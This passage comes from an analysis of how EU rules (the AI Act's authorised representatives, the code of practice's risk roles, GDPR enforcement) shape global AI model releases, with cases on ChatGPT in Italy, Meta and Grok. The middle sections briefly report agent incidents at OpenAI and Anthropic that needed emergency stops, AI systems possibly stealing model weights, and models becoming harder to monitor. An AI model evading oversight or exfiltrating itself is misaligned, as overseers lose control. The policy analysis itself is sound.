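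The position after launch is less clear. Article 54 requires an appointment before the model goes on the market, and the company made one. The article doesn't expressly require a replacement or set a deadline for one. A provider probably still needs a representative for as long as it offers the model, because ten years of record-keeping and cooperation would make little sense otherwise. If so, the provider is in breach until it finds a new one. Friedl describes failure to appoint a representative as formal non-compliance, and says the authorities should restrict or prohibit the model if the provider doesn't fix it.

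In both cases the main effect is to alert the regulator. This is valuable because an ordinary objection can stay inside the company, but the representative's has to reach the regulator. The AI Office can also easily prove that a representative is missing, while it could take months to establish that a risk assessment is inadequate.

Read literally, Article 54 requires the representative to quit over any breach by the provider, whether it involves late paperwork or a dangerous model. The article provides no formal warning with time to correct the problem, although the representative can still raise it informally first. Quitting also leaves the AI Office without a local contact just when it has most reason to want one, and the article doesn't specify who keeps the European copy of the documents afterwards.

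A commercial representative that quits loses a client, and perhaps other clients who hear about it. The threat of a fine could outweigh this, but the Commission probably can't fine an Article 54 representative, even one that kept quiet about an obvious breach. The fines for general-purpose models are in Article 101, which is addressed to providers. Friedl believes that representatives can be fined under Article 99(4)(b), but that clause covers the representatives of companies that provide high-risk AI systems, whom the Act regulates separately in Article 22. A client might still sue its representative, but is unlikely to do so for failing to report the client's own breach.

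Sparing the representative is fair insofar as it never controlled the release. But the party the AI Office can most easily question then has little to fear from giving a poor answer. By Bovens's definition of accountability, the representative owes an explanation, but the provider faces the consequences.

### American companies with an Irish subsidiary

Article 54 covers only providers established outside the EU, so it matters which company in a group is the provider. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU. If this is legally correct, those models need no authorised representative, and the Irish company itself carries the provider's duties and the risk of fines. The EU would then have a company in Europe it can punish, but nobody at OpenAI Ireland would have the representative's duty to quit and report.

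If the American parent is the provider, it has to appoint a representative but can choose its own subsidiary. Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the Act's definition, which covers any person or company in the EU that has accepted a written mandate from the provider. It doesn't require independence. A subsidiary will usually know more than an outside firm would, and its staff can talk to engineers in person if some of them work in the same building. But the parent chooses the subsidiary's directors, who would have to report their owner to a regulator. Thompson's conflict between independence and knowledge is therefore hard to avoid.

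Company names in consumer terms don't show which arrangement applies. In a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, Anthropic identifies Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the company that provides Claude.ai in the EU. But offering a chatbot and providing the model behind it are separate legal roles, and a different Anthropic company could be the model's provider.

### Commitment 8: responsibility by rank

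The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which the experts who led the drafting assumed would come from about 5 to 15 providers. In Commitment 8 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing those risks. The code describes four responsibilities and a recommended way to allocate them.

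| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research or product, and managers below them |
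| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management, checking it and conducting risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines of defence, with the board above them. The owners are the first line, the monitoring executive leads the second, and assurance is the third.

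Under the code's model arrangement, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. A head of research who is behind schedule, for example, has a motive to accept a thin risk assessment. The code presumes that a company following this arrangement has defined its responsibilities properly, but a company can choose another arrangement and argue that it is just as clear. Anthropic would probably have failed the separation condition if it had counted Jared Kaplan, who was both its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, as its monitoring executive. It could have met the condition by giving the monitoring role to somebody else and treating Kaplan as a risk owner.

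The code assigns these duties to the board, executive management, operational teams, and internal and external assurance providers. These levels form a hierarchy, and none of them is a country office, a subsidiary or an authorised representative. A compliance officer in Dublin might belong to an operational team or work for the monitoring executive, but she would have only the authority her superiors delegated to her.

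There is a good argument for keeping responsibility at the top. Only headquarters can retrain the model or rebuild its main safeguards, so a European "owner" of bioweapons risk couldn't reduce it. Having one accountable executive per region would also recreate the problem of many hands.

By this argument, regional officers shouldn't own the risk, but they still need a reliable way to report what they find. The code is vaguer about this. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff who are comfortable raising concerns and reporting channels that people use, but these are only examples, and a signatory can choose others. The code doesn't require that a serious regional finding reach the risk owner before a launch.

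The AI Office has partly filled this gap with a secure whistleblower tool. People who work with a provider can use it to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An officer at OpenAI Ireland could therefore alert the regulator even though, unlike a representative, she has no mandate she could terminate. She would take a personal risk that a representative with a legal duty to report does not take, but she wouldn't have to leave her post.

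### Measure 4.2: deciding whether to go ahead

Commitment 8 allocates responsibility for managing risk, but the rule on approving a release is in Measure 4.2. Under that measure, signatories will proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

To make that determination, a company first defines measurable tiers of risk, or other criteria where tiers don't suit, and explains why they are adequate. It then compares the model with them, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate what the model can do. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must do three things before proceeding:

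- hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary
- add safety or security measures
- assess the risks again from the beginning

On paper, this requirement to stop is stronger than those in most companies' own policies, because it covers development as well as release. The test also concerns the risk from the model itself, wherever its users are, so the natural response to failing it is to halt worldwide. A company might try to satisfy the measure by releasing the model everywhere except the EU, arguing that the Act regulates only the European market. The words "development" and "use" weaken that argument, but the code doesn't expressly rule it out.

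The larger weakness is that each company sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office therefore can't see crucial decisions, including what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She thinks the law doesn't compel providers to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible.

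This is somewhat too pessimistic for companies that signed the chapter. They must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why they think the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, and how they decided to proceed, including how outside evaluators influenced the decision, if they did. But Martino Lena is right about the finer choices. A company can describe its process at length without naming the executive who approved the release or recording that someone wanted another month of tests.

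The company also doesn't have to give the AI Office the report until the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith and sends the main reasons first, it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. Its general framework has to be ready at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office can question the company's reasoning once people are using the model, but the code doesn't give it the power to approve or reject the model beforehand.

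MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* reported that Anthropic had decided to sign the code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to demonstrate by other means that it complies.

### The Commission's powers and how far they reach

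Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information and documents, evaluate models itself and require a provider to correct problems. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, including all the largest developers.

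The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers concern the EU market, so an order would probably lead the company to withhold the model only in that region. If the model's weights were downloadable, the company could stop offering the file in Europe, but nobody could retrieve the copies people already had.

Two other powers, to require fixes and to impose fines, reach further in practice. If the Commission requires a company to fix a safeguard, the company may well fix it for everybody, because keeping a deliberately worse version for other countries costs money and looks bad. Fines are a share of worldwide turnover, so a company that earns €30 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe, risks a fine of up to €900 million, or 15% of its European revenue. A fine that large gives headquarters a reason to listen to its European compliance staff even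 if it has given them no formal power. It also gives headquarters a reason to consider leaving the European market, although most companies would have to be very pessimistic about their compliance before leaving made financial sense.

Fines apply to the provider as an organisation. The code's hierarchy may help the AI Office identify the responsible executive, but these powers do not allow it to fine her.

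### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators got, how companies acted on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. More than 30 companies got separate requests about copyright.

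A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler took the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents. He found the office's approach before August very cooperative. He founded a firm that sells representation, so he has first-hand experience and an interest in companies taking the duty seriously.

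The Commission's language became sharper in September, after the public learned more about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Three days later, he said that companies had to prove their services were safe to operate in the EU, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Act doesn't generally require the Commission's approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, although the spokesperson's remark sounds like a licensing rule. The report mentions no order to any company.

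The Commission then turned to the Hugging Face break-in and the similar incidents at Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

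The Commission may next open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

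The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, so the lawyers Constantin mentions think the Commission can't act on them. If they are right, the Act is weakest at the stage where OpenAI needed most of its emergency stops in 2026. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The code partly supports this, since signatories accept that they should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code probably can't enlarge the Commission's power to fine, so the argument will have to rest on the Act.

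The four questions have fairly clear answers for these incidents. The companies had the details first, and months later the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Company staff could stop the tests, but the Commission's power to withdraw a model would not have stopped a test on an unreleased one. OpenAI's first stop covered certain research runs, regardless of where the models' eventual users might live. The Commission put its questions to the two companies, which replied as organisations.

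Uuk also reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They single out Anthropic's Mythos for its dangerous cyberattack abilities and object that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The second point seems stronger, because the power to recall a model is of limited use to a regulator that can't check whether the model is dangerous. The people who led the drafting of the code had already warned that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff.

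### A European rule that changed Claude everywhere

Article 50 of the Act has already changed a global product without anyone withdrawing it. Its transparency rules, some of which took effect on 2 August 2026, require companies serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic signed a separate code of practice on the subject in July and decided to mark Claude's output worldwide.

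Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good choices for its next word and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but software with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote the passage. The method doesn't work well on short texts or where only one word is suitable.

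Anthropic says the scope is worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It doesn't elaborate, but some of the difficulties are easy to guess. Businesses reach Claude through cloud companies and build it into their own products, so Anthropic may not know where the final reader is. Text can also move between regions after it is generated, as when someone in Chicago generates a paragraph that a colleague publishes in Berlin.

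The change extends to models that Anthropic released long before the rule applied. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, although on several older models they may be unreliable under some settings. Only regulators, journalists, researchers and others with a claim under the European code, including EU civil society groups, get access to the detector. A reader in Brazil may therefore get watermarked text and have no way to check it.

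This is good evidence that a regional rule can change a model for everyone, but it doesn't show that a regional stop would spread in the same way. Anthropic reports that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, a negligible effect on speed, and no effect on price. Limiting it to Europe would have been harder than applying it everywhere. A withdrawal is easier to limit to Europe, because a company can block European users fairly easily and would lose a great deal of money by blocking everyone else. Anthropic has also kept the option of narrowing the watermark later, since it plans to keep evaluating other approaches.

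## European data protection: models held back from one region

Watermarking cost Anthropic so little that the company applied it everywhere. When European rules have looked expensive or unclear, AI companies have sometimes kept products out of Europe instead. Those rules usually came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and has been applied to AI for longer than the AI Act.

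The GDPR deals with regional power in two places. It requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who is independent but can't stop anything. It also gives companies the valuable privilege of a single lead regulator for all of Europe if their European office actually makes the decisions about personal data.

### An independent officer without a veto

Under Articles 37 to 39, a company needs a data protection officer if its core business involves monitoring people regularly on a large scale, or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health records. A company whose chatbot stores conversations with millions of Europeans would find it hard to argue that it is exempt. The officer advises and monitors the company and deals with the regulator.

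The officer has unusually strong protection for an employee. The company must involve her in good time in every issue that concerns personal data. It may not tell her how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management, so a regional manager can't hold back bad news. It is less certain which company's management that is. If an Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for the data, she might report to its directors and never to the parent company's chief executive in California.

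Management may act against the data protection officer's advice, and guidelines from the European regulators only recommend that the company write down its reasons. A company could not fix this by giving her the final say. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, that an officer may have a conflict of interest if her other duties include deciding why and how the company uses personal data. The law therefore gives her a well-protected right to object but keeps her from becoming the decision owner.

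The data protection officer's best way to stop a project is through the regulator. Before a risky use of data, the company must assess the likely effects and ask for her advice. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. So if she persuades the company that the risk is that high, it must bring in the regulator, which can forbid the project. If she doesn't persuade the company, she has no duty to report it, whereas the AI Act's authorised representative must resign and explain why.

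Under the GDPR, a group of companies can share one data protection officer if every office can easily reach her. The regulation doesn't expressly require her to work in Europe, so she may not be a regional officer.

### A legal test of whether the European office has power

Every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) has its own data protection authority. An AI company with no base in the area can face the authorities of all 30 countries at once. A company with a "main establishment" there deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where that establishment is. The GDPR calls this the one-stop shop.

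In October 2023, France's data protection authority asked whether a company's head office in the EU automatically counts as its main establishment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, replied on 13 February 2024 that it does not. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), the office must decide the purposes and means of the data processing (roughly, why and how the company uses the data) and have the power to get those decisions implemented. If that power lies outside the EU, the company has no main establishment there, and any national authority can act.

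The board relied partly on the law's history. The European Commission's original proposal would have let a company have a main establishment even if it made none of these decisions in the EU, but legislators deleted that passage. The board also argued, on practical grounds, that a lead authority should be able to send its orders directly to the office that can change how the company uses the data. This is close to the general argument for having a decision owner.

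Suppose an American company has offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin. Executives in San Francisco decide to train the next model on users' chats, and the Dublin office writes the European privacy notice. The Dublin office did not decide how the chats would be used, so it is not the main establishment for that training. It would probably qualify if it could refuse the use of European chats and the engineers in San Francisco had to comply. The test applies separately to each use of data, so the Dublin office might still be the main establishment for customer records.

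Because the company bears the burden of proof, headquarters has a reason to delegate real power to Europe, but also a reason to produce documents claiming that it has. The board mentions a company's privacy policy and its records of data processing as relevant evidence, and the company writes both. The authorities can ask for more evidence and reject the claim. A case where the Dublin office refused and headquarters gave way would be much more convincing than a policy.

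The test covers only decisions about personal data, so an office could control how all European chat data is used and still have no say over the launch of a model that can help somebody build a weapon. The board also did not address companies with only one establishment in the EU, which may qualify for the one-stop shop on other grounds. A company with a single small office in Dublin may therefore have less to prove than one with offices in five countries.

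### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI had no establishment in Europe when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the breach from press reports. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, between the breach and the ban, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*.

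On 11 April the Garante conditionally suspended its ban, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month. OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give EU citizens a new form for keeping their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age-verification system. Chiara (2025) describes further steps to keep personal data out of fine-tuning datasets, and an option for users to keep their conversations out of training.

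Some of these changes reached people outside Italy, and the steps on fine-tuning may have affected later models everywhere, but none of them involved withdrawing or retraining the model already in use. That model had learned from whatever data about Italians was in its training set, and somebody in Paris could still ask it about a person in Milan throughout the ban. The Cross-Border Data Forum mentions another complaint, in which a Polish security researcher objected to biographical details that ChatGPT had made up about him. Blocking the service in Poland would likewise not have kept people in other countries from reading them.

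It is unclear who at OpenAI ordered the Italian suspension, and the court that later heard the case names nobody in its account of the facts. It is unlikely to have been a European compliance officer, because the Irish company was less than a week old and OpenAI had few regional compliance staff to advise it when the regulator acted. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks that pressure from regulators contributed to OpenAI's decisions to set up in Europe and appoint a data protection officer, and that OpenAI would have done neither voluntarily. It is hard to verify that OpenAI would not have acted voluntarily, since a company growing that fast would probably have opened a European office anyway.

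The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, two days after the EDPB adopted its opinion, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told OpenAI that it recognised the Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante continued its case and on 2 November fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to report the breach. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

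On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations that had ended by February 2024, and that only continuing ones had to be transferred to the Irish authority. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a European establishment before the original authority has made a final decision. The Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it over in February 2024.

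The judgment calls OpenAI Ireland OpenAI's "single establishment", a situation the EDPB's 2024 opinion does not address. The reasoning depended on when the Dublin office gained its status, not on whether anyone there could make the San Francisco office change its use of data. OpenAI therefore benefited from having a European office, though the case did not settle how much power that office had.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. The rule is simple, because nobody has to decide whether a violation is over before deciding which authority should investigate it, but it lets a company change its regulator mid-case by opening an office. PPC Land notes that the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

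The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Other European authorities had already passed their files to the DPC, which could in principle take up the same questions. As of March 2026, the Garante could still appeal. OpenAI had been accountable to the Garante in Bovens's sense, but the largest consequence was lifted before any court had ruled on its conduct.

### Meta's pause in 2024

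In March 2024 Meta told the DPC, its lead regulator, that it planned to train its language models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May it sent more than two billion notifications and emails explaining the plan and linking to an objection form. It got into trouble before it had used the data, and paused the plan on 14 June, with training due to start that month.

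Accounts of the pause differ. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), Meta said it was disappointed by the DPC's request for a delay. The DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause". A month later, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2024) that the regulators had ordered the pause. The difference matters because a company can challenge a formal order in court and the regulator has to justify it, while an informal request leaves much less to review.

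Meta had good reason to comply with a request. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of European posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice (DPC, 2024). The DPC may not have been eager to confront Meta, though. heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* reported that the regulator had first intended to approve Meta's plan and wanted further talks only after protests.

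Fratta, a director in Meta's privacy policy team, wrote "we" throughout and did not identify who made the decision. Meta's European staff presumably handled much of the contact with the DPC, but it is unknown whether any of them recommended a pause or whether headquarters would have listened. This uncertainty is awkward under the main establishment test, because Meta has offices in several EU countries. If Ireland was properly its lead regulator for this training, somebody in Dublin should have had the power to decide on it.

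The pause also delayed Meta AI, the company's assistant, which was already available in other parts of the world. Fratta wrote that Meta could not launch it in Europe for the time being because without local data it would be "a second-rate experience". Meta launched a text version in Europe in March 2025, two months before it began training on the European posts, so the data was not strictly necessary. In June 2024 the company may have wanted Europeans to blame their regulators for the wait.

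In July 2024, Axios reported that Meta would also withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle text, images, audio and video, from the EU, along with later multimodal models. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was about the GDPR's rules on training data, not the AI Act. The UK, whose privacy law is nearly identical, would get the model, and the EU would still get a larger text-only one. Meta planned to release the multimodal weights under an open licence, so it could do little to stop people in the EU from obtaining copies, and the decision would mainly affect companies that wanted to comply with the licence.

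Meta's training on European posts began on 27 May 2025, after the DPC had asked the EDPB for general guidance on AI models and Meta had revised its plans. The DPC (2025) lists what Meta changed:

- clearer notices, more time to respond and an objection form that was easier to use
- removal of identifying details, and filters on both the training data and the model's output
- new versions of its risk assessments and other legal documents

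The DPC also required a report, due in October 2025, on how well these safeguards worked. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal. This seems too generous, because Meta kept its central idea of training on adults' public posts unless they objected. But the filters could matter a good deal to somebody whose address appears in an old post.

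Meta intended to use the posts in the same Llama models that it released worldwide, so for almost a year the DPC's intervention also kept the data out of models that Americans and Brazilians used. Meta continued to train models on other material and release them. The DPC does not specify whether the new output filters apply outside Europe.

### 375 releases

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the best available count of how often companies hold models back. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and uses the United States as the baseline.

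| Releases delayed or withheld | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |

These percentages come to roughly 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI reports 68 cases in total, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was held back from both markets. It attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for local languages or a product that wasn't ready. The summary does not explain the remaining three.

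Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. It seems to have held back images, audio and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK, although several models went only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that this may be because the companies' compliance departments had matured, the companies had more to gain from releasing widely, or regulators had clarified the rules. It thinks that American national security concerns may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans.

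Even the most prominent delay in the data was only partial. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a measure of overall ability), reached Europeans as a web app 71 days after Americans. European developers could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so Anthropic didn't consider the problem that held back the app a reason to keep the model itself out of Europe.

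GovAI's researchers inferred the most likely cause of each delay from public sources, and they call their attributions tentative. John Lidiard, a co-author, was less cautious when he told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that European regulation "led frontier AI companies to sometimes delay model releases". Public sources often include the company's own explanation, and a company that wants looser rules has a motive to blame the law. The attributions may also miss some delays that the law did cause, since a company can say a model is "not ready" when its lawyers have stopped the launch.

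GovAI's data can't show who made a decision. Meta might withhold a model because a lawyer in Dublin objected, because the general counsel in California expected a fine, or because an executive wanted to pressure Brussels, and each case would appear in the data as a regulatory delay.

The number of delays is also a poor measure of how much influence local officers have. Suppose an officer finds a privacy flaw a month before launch. The model launches on schedule if headquarters either fixes the flaw in time or ignores her. The European launch is delayed only if headquarters takes her seriously enough to hold the model back but doesn't fix the flaw in time. The absence of delays in early 2026 might therefore mean that companies had begun to involve their European staff earlier, or that they had stopped listening to them.

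### Influence, or a way to release elsewhere

Both episodes can be put to the same four questions.

| Question | ChatGPT in Italy | Meta's training and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the problem? | OpenAI, and the Garante through the press | Meta, and the DPC from March 2024 |
| Who could stop the model? | OpenAI. The Garante could ban the processing of data about people in Italy | Meta. The DPC could ask, and go to court if Meta refused |
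| How far did the stop reach? | One country | The assistant's launch in Europe, and the use of European posts in models for the whole world |
| Who answered afterwards? | OpenAI, as a company. The court annulled its fine | Meta, as a company, in talks and reports to the DPC |

There is good evidence that regulators influenced the companies, but very little that the companies' own European staff did. If local officers got their influence from the text of the law, officers in the UK and the EU should have had about the same amount, since the two laws are similar. Yet Meta planned to launch its multimodal model in the UK and withhold it from the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. A data protection officer's advice probably carries more weight when headquarters has recently seen a regulator act on similar advice.

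A regional compliance officer could also lose influence after a case like Meta's. Fratta complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, while Meta, which had consulted the DPC beforehand, had to wait. Meta had an interest in presenting it this way, but an executive who believed it might conclude that consulting the regulator was a mistake. The next officer to recommend approaching the DPC early would then find it harder to persuade the company.

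The more critical view is that regional law let headquarters release models elsewhere without fixing anything, which describes the multimodal Llama model fairly well. Whether this is a failure depends on the problem. If a company lacks a legal basis that European law requires and American law doesn't, there may be nothing to fix in America, and withholding the product from Europe is reasonable. But some of the complaints about ChatGPT also applied outside Europe. False statements about real people are a flaw in any country, and PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset.

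The timing of a regulator's intervention seems to matter more than its formal reach. The Garante acted after OpenAI had trained its model, so it could keep the product away from Italians but couldn't get their data out of the weights. The DPC acted before Meta had trained on the posts, so a regional regulator's request protected Europeans' data wherever people used the model. A regional officer who wants to change a global model should therefore try to see the plans for the training data, not only the launch. The GDPR helps by requiring the company to involve her early. It helps less with dangerous abilities, which may become apparent only once the model exists.

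Regulators may already hold better evidence of the European compliance officer's influence. A company that claims Dublin as its main establishment must be able to show that its office there decides how the company uses personal data and can have those decisions carried out. The DPC could publish, for each large AI company, which decisions that claim covers and whether headquarters has ever had to accept a refusal from Dublin. Readers could then tell whether a European office has refused a plan or only written the privacy notice, and the DPC would not have to reveal much about the models.

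## Grok's image tool: one model restricted country by country

The social network X (formerly Twitter) operates in Europe through a company in Dublin. xAI, a separate company in California, builds Grok, the chatbot that X users can call on in public posts. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, on an enormous scale. Most of the European investigations that followed concern the platform. The Dublin company could presumably have removed Grok from X in Europe, but it couldn't have changed the model.

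X and xAI applied some restrictions everywhere and others only in countries where the images were illegal.

### From the launch to the first restrictions

On or around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit images on the platform with Grok, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) in a later lawsuit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including 23,338 that appeared to depict children. The court reported these figures as the group's estimate and did not check them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more certain than an estimate from a sample allows.

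Journalists who asked about the images at first got only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI*. But the companies' lawyers later wrote that on or around 4 January xAI had strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of minors. If so, someone at xAI was taking the problem seriously within a week of the launch.

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and xAI sent a separate reply the same day. Around the same time, X limited image generation to paying users, but TechSpot found that the limit stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, in Grok's own app, or by long-pressing a picture in X's app.

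Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced technical limits on undressing real people in images, and Musk publicly asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. Ofcom welcomed the limits but kept its investigation open. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January.

All three countries restored access: the Philippines on 21 January, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Malaysia did so after X announced more safeguards, and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The blocks therefore gave each government some bargaining power, although later tests cast doubt on how well the safeguards worked.

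### Three companies and their regulators

The Amsterdam judgment describes how Musk's companies divided the work. X.AI LLC, in Palo Alto, develops, trains and maintains Grok, including its safeguards, and offers it through its own website and app. X Corp., in Texas, runs X in most of the world. X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, runs X in the European Economic Area and the UK.

Users hardly noticed these boundaries. An "Edit image with Grok" button on X sent them to Grok's website or app, and a button there let them share the result on X. An image could therefore pass from the Dublin company's service to the Californian company's and back in a minute or two, but the authorities had to decide which company to address.

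| Authority | Date of opening or filing | Company addressed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | The Dublin company | Illegal content on X in the UK, and at first also the protection of children |
| European Commission | 26 January | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | X and xAI | Use of personal data in developing and deploying Grok |
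| Irish Data Protection Commission | 17 February | The Dublin company | Use of Europeans' personal data in the images |
| Amsterdam District Court | 19 February | All three companies | A foundation's request for an immediate ban |

Ofcom had the most trouble with the division. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers social networks, search services and pornography, but not every chatbot. If someone in the UK used Grok to undress a colleague in a picture posted as a public reply on X, Ofcom could investigate how X had handled the risk. But if the user made the same picture in Grok's own app and kept it on their phone, Ofcom could not investigate its creation. It could still investigate whether xAI kept children away from pornography, and was considering doing so.

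Data protection authorities could examine more of the model's development. The Information Commissioner's Office included both Grok's development and its use in its inquiry. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the Dublin company's lead regulator, is examining, among other things, whether the company built privacy into the feature and assessed its impact beforehand. The Data Protection Commission (2025) had already opened an inquiry into the same company in April 2025 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. In both inquiries, the Irish regulator has questioned the Dublin company about a model that xAI developed.

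Addressing the local company can still put pressure on the whole group, because Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

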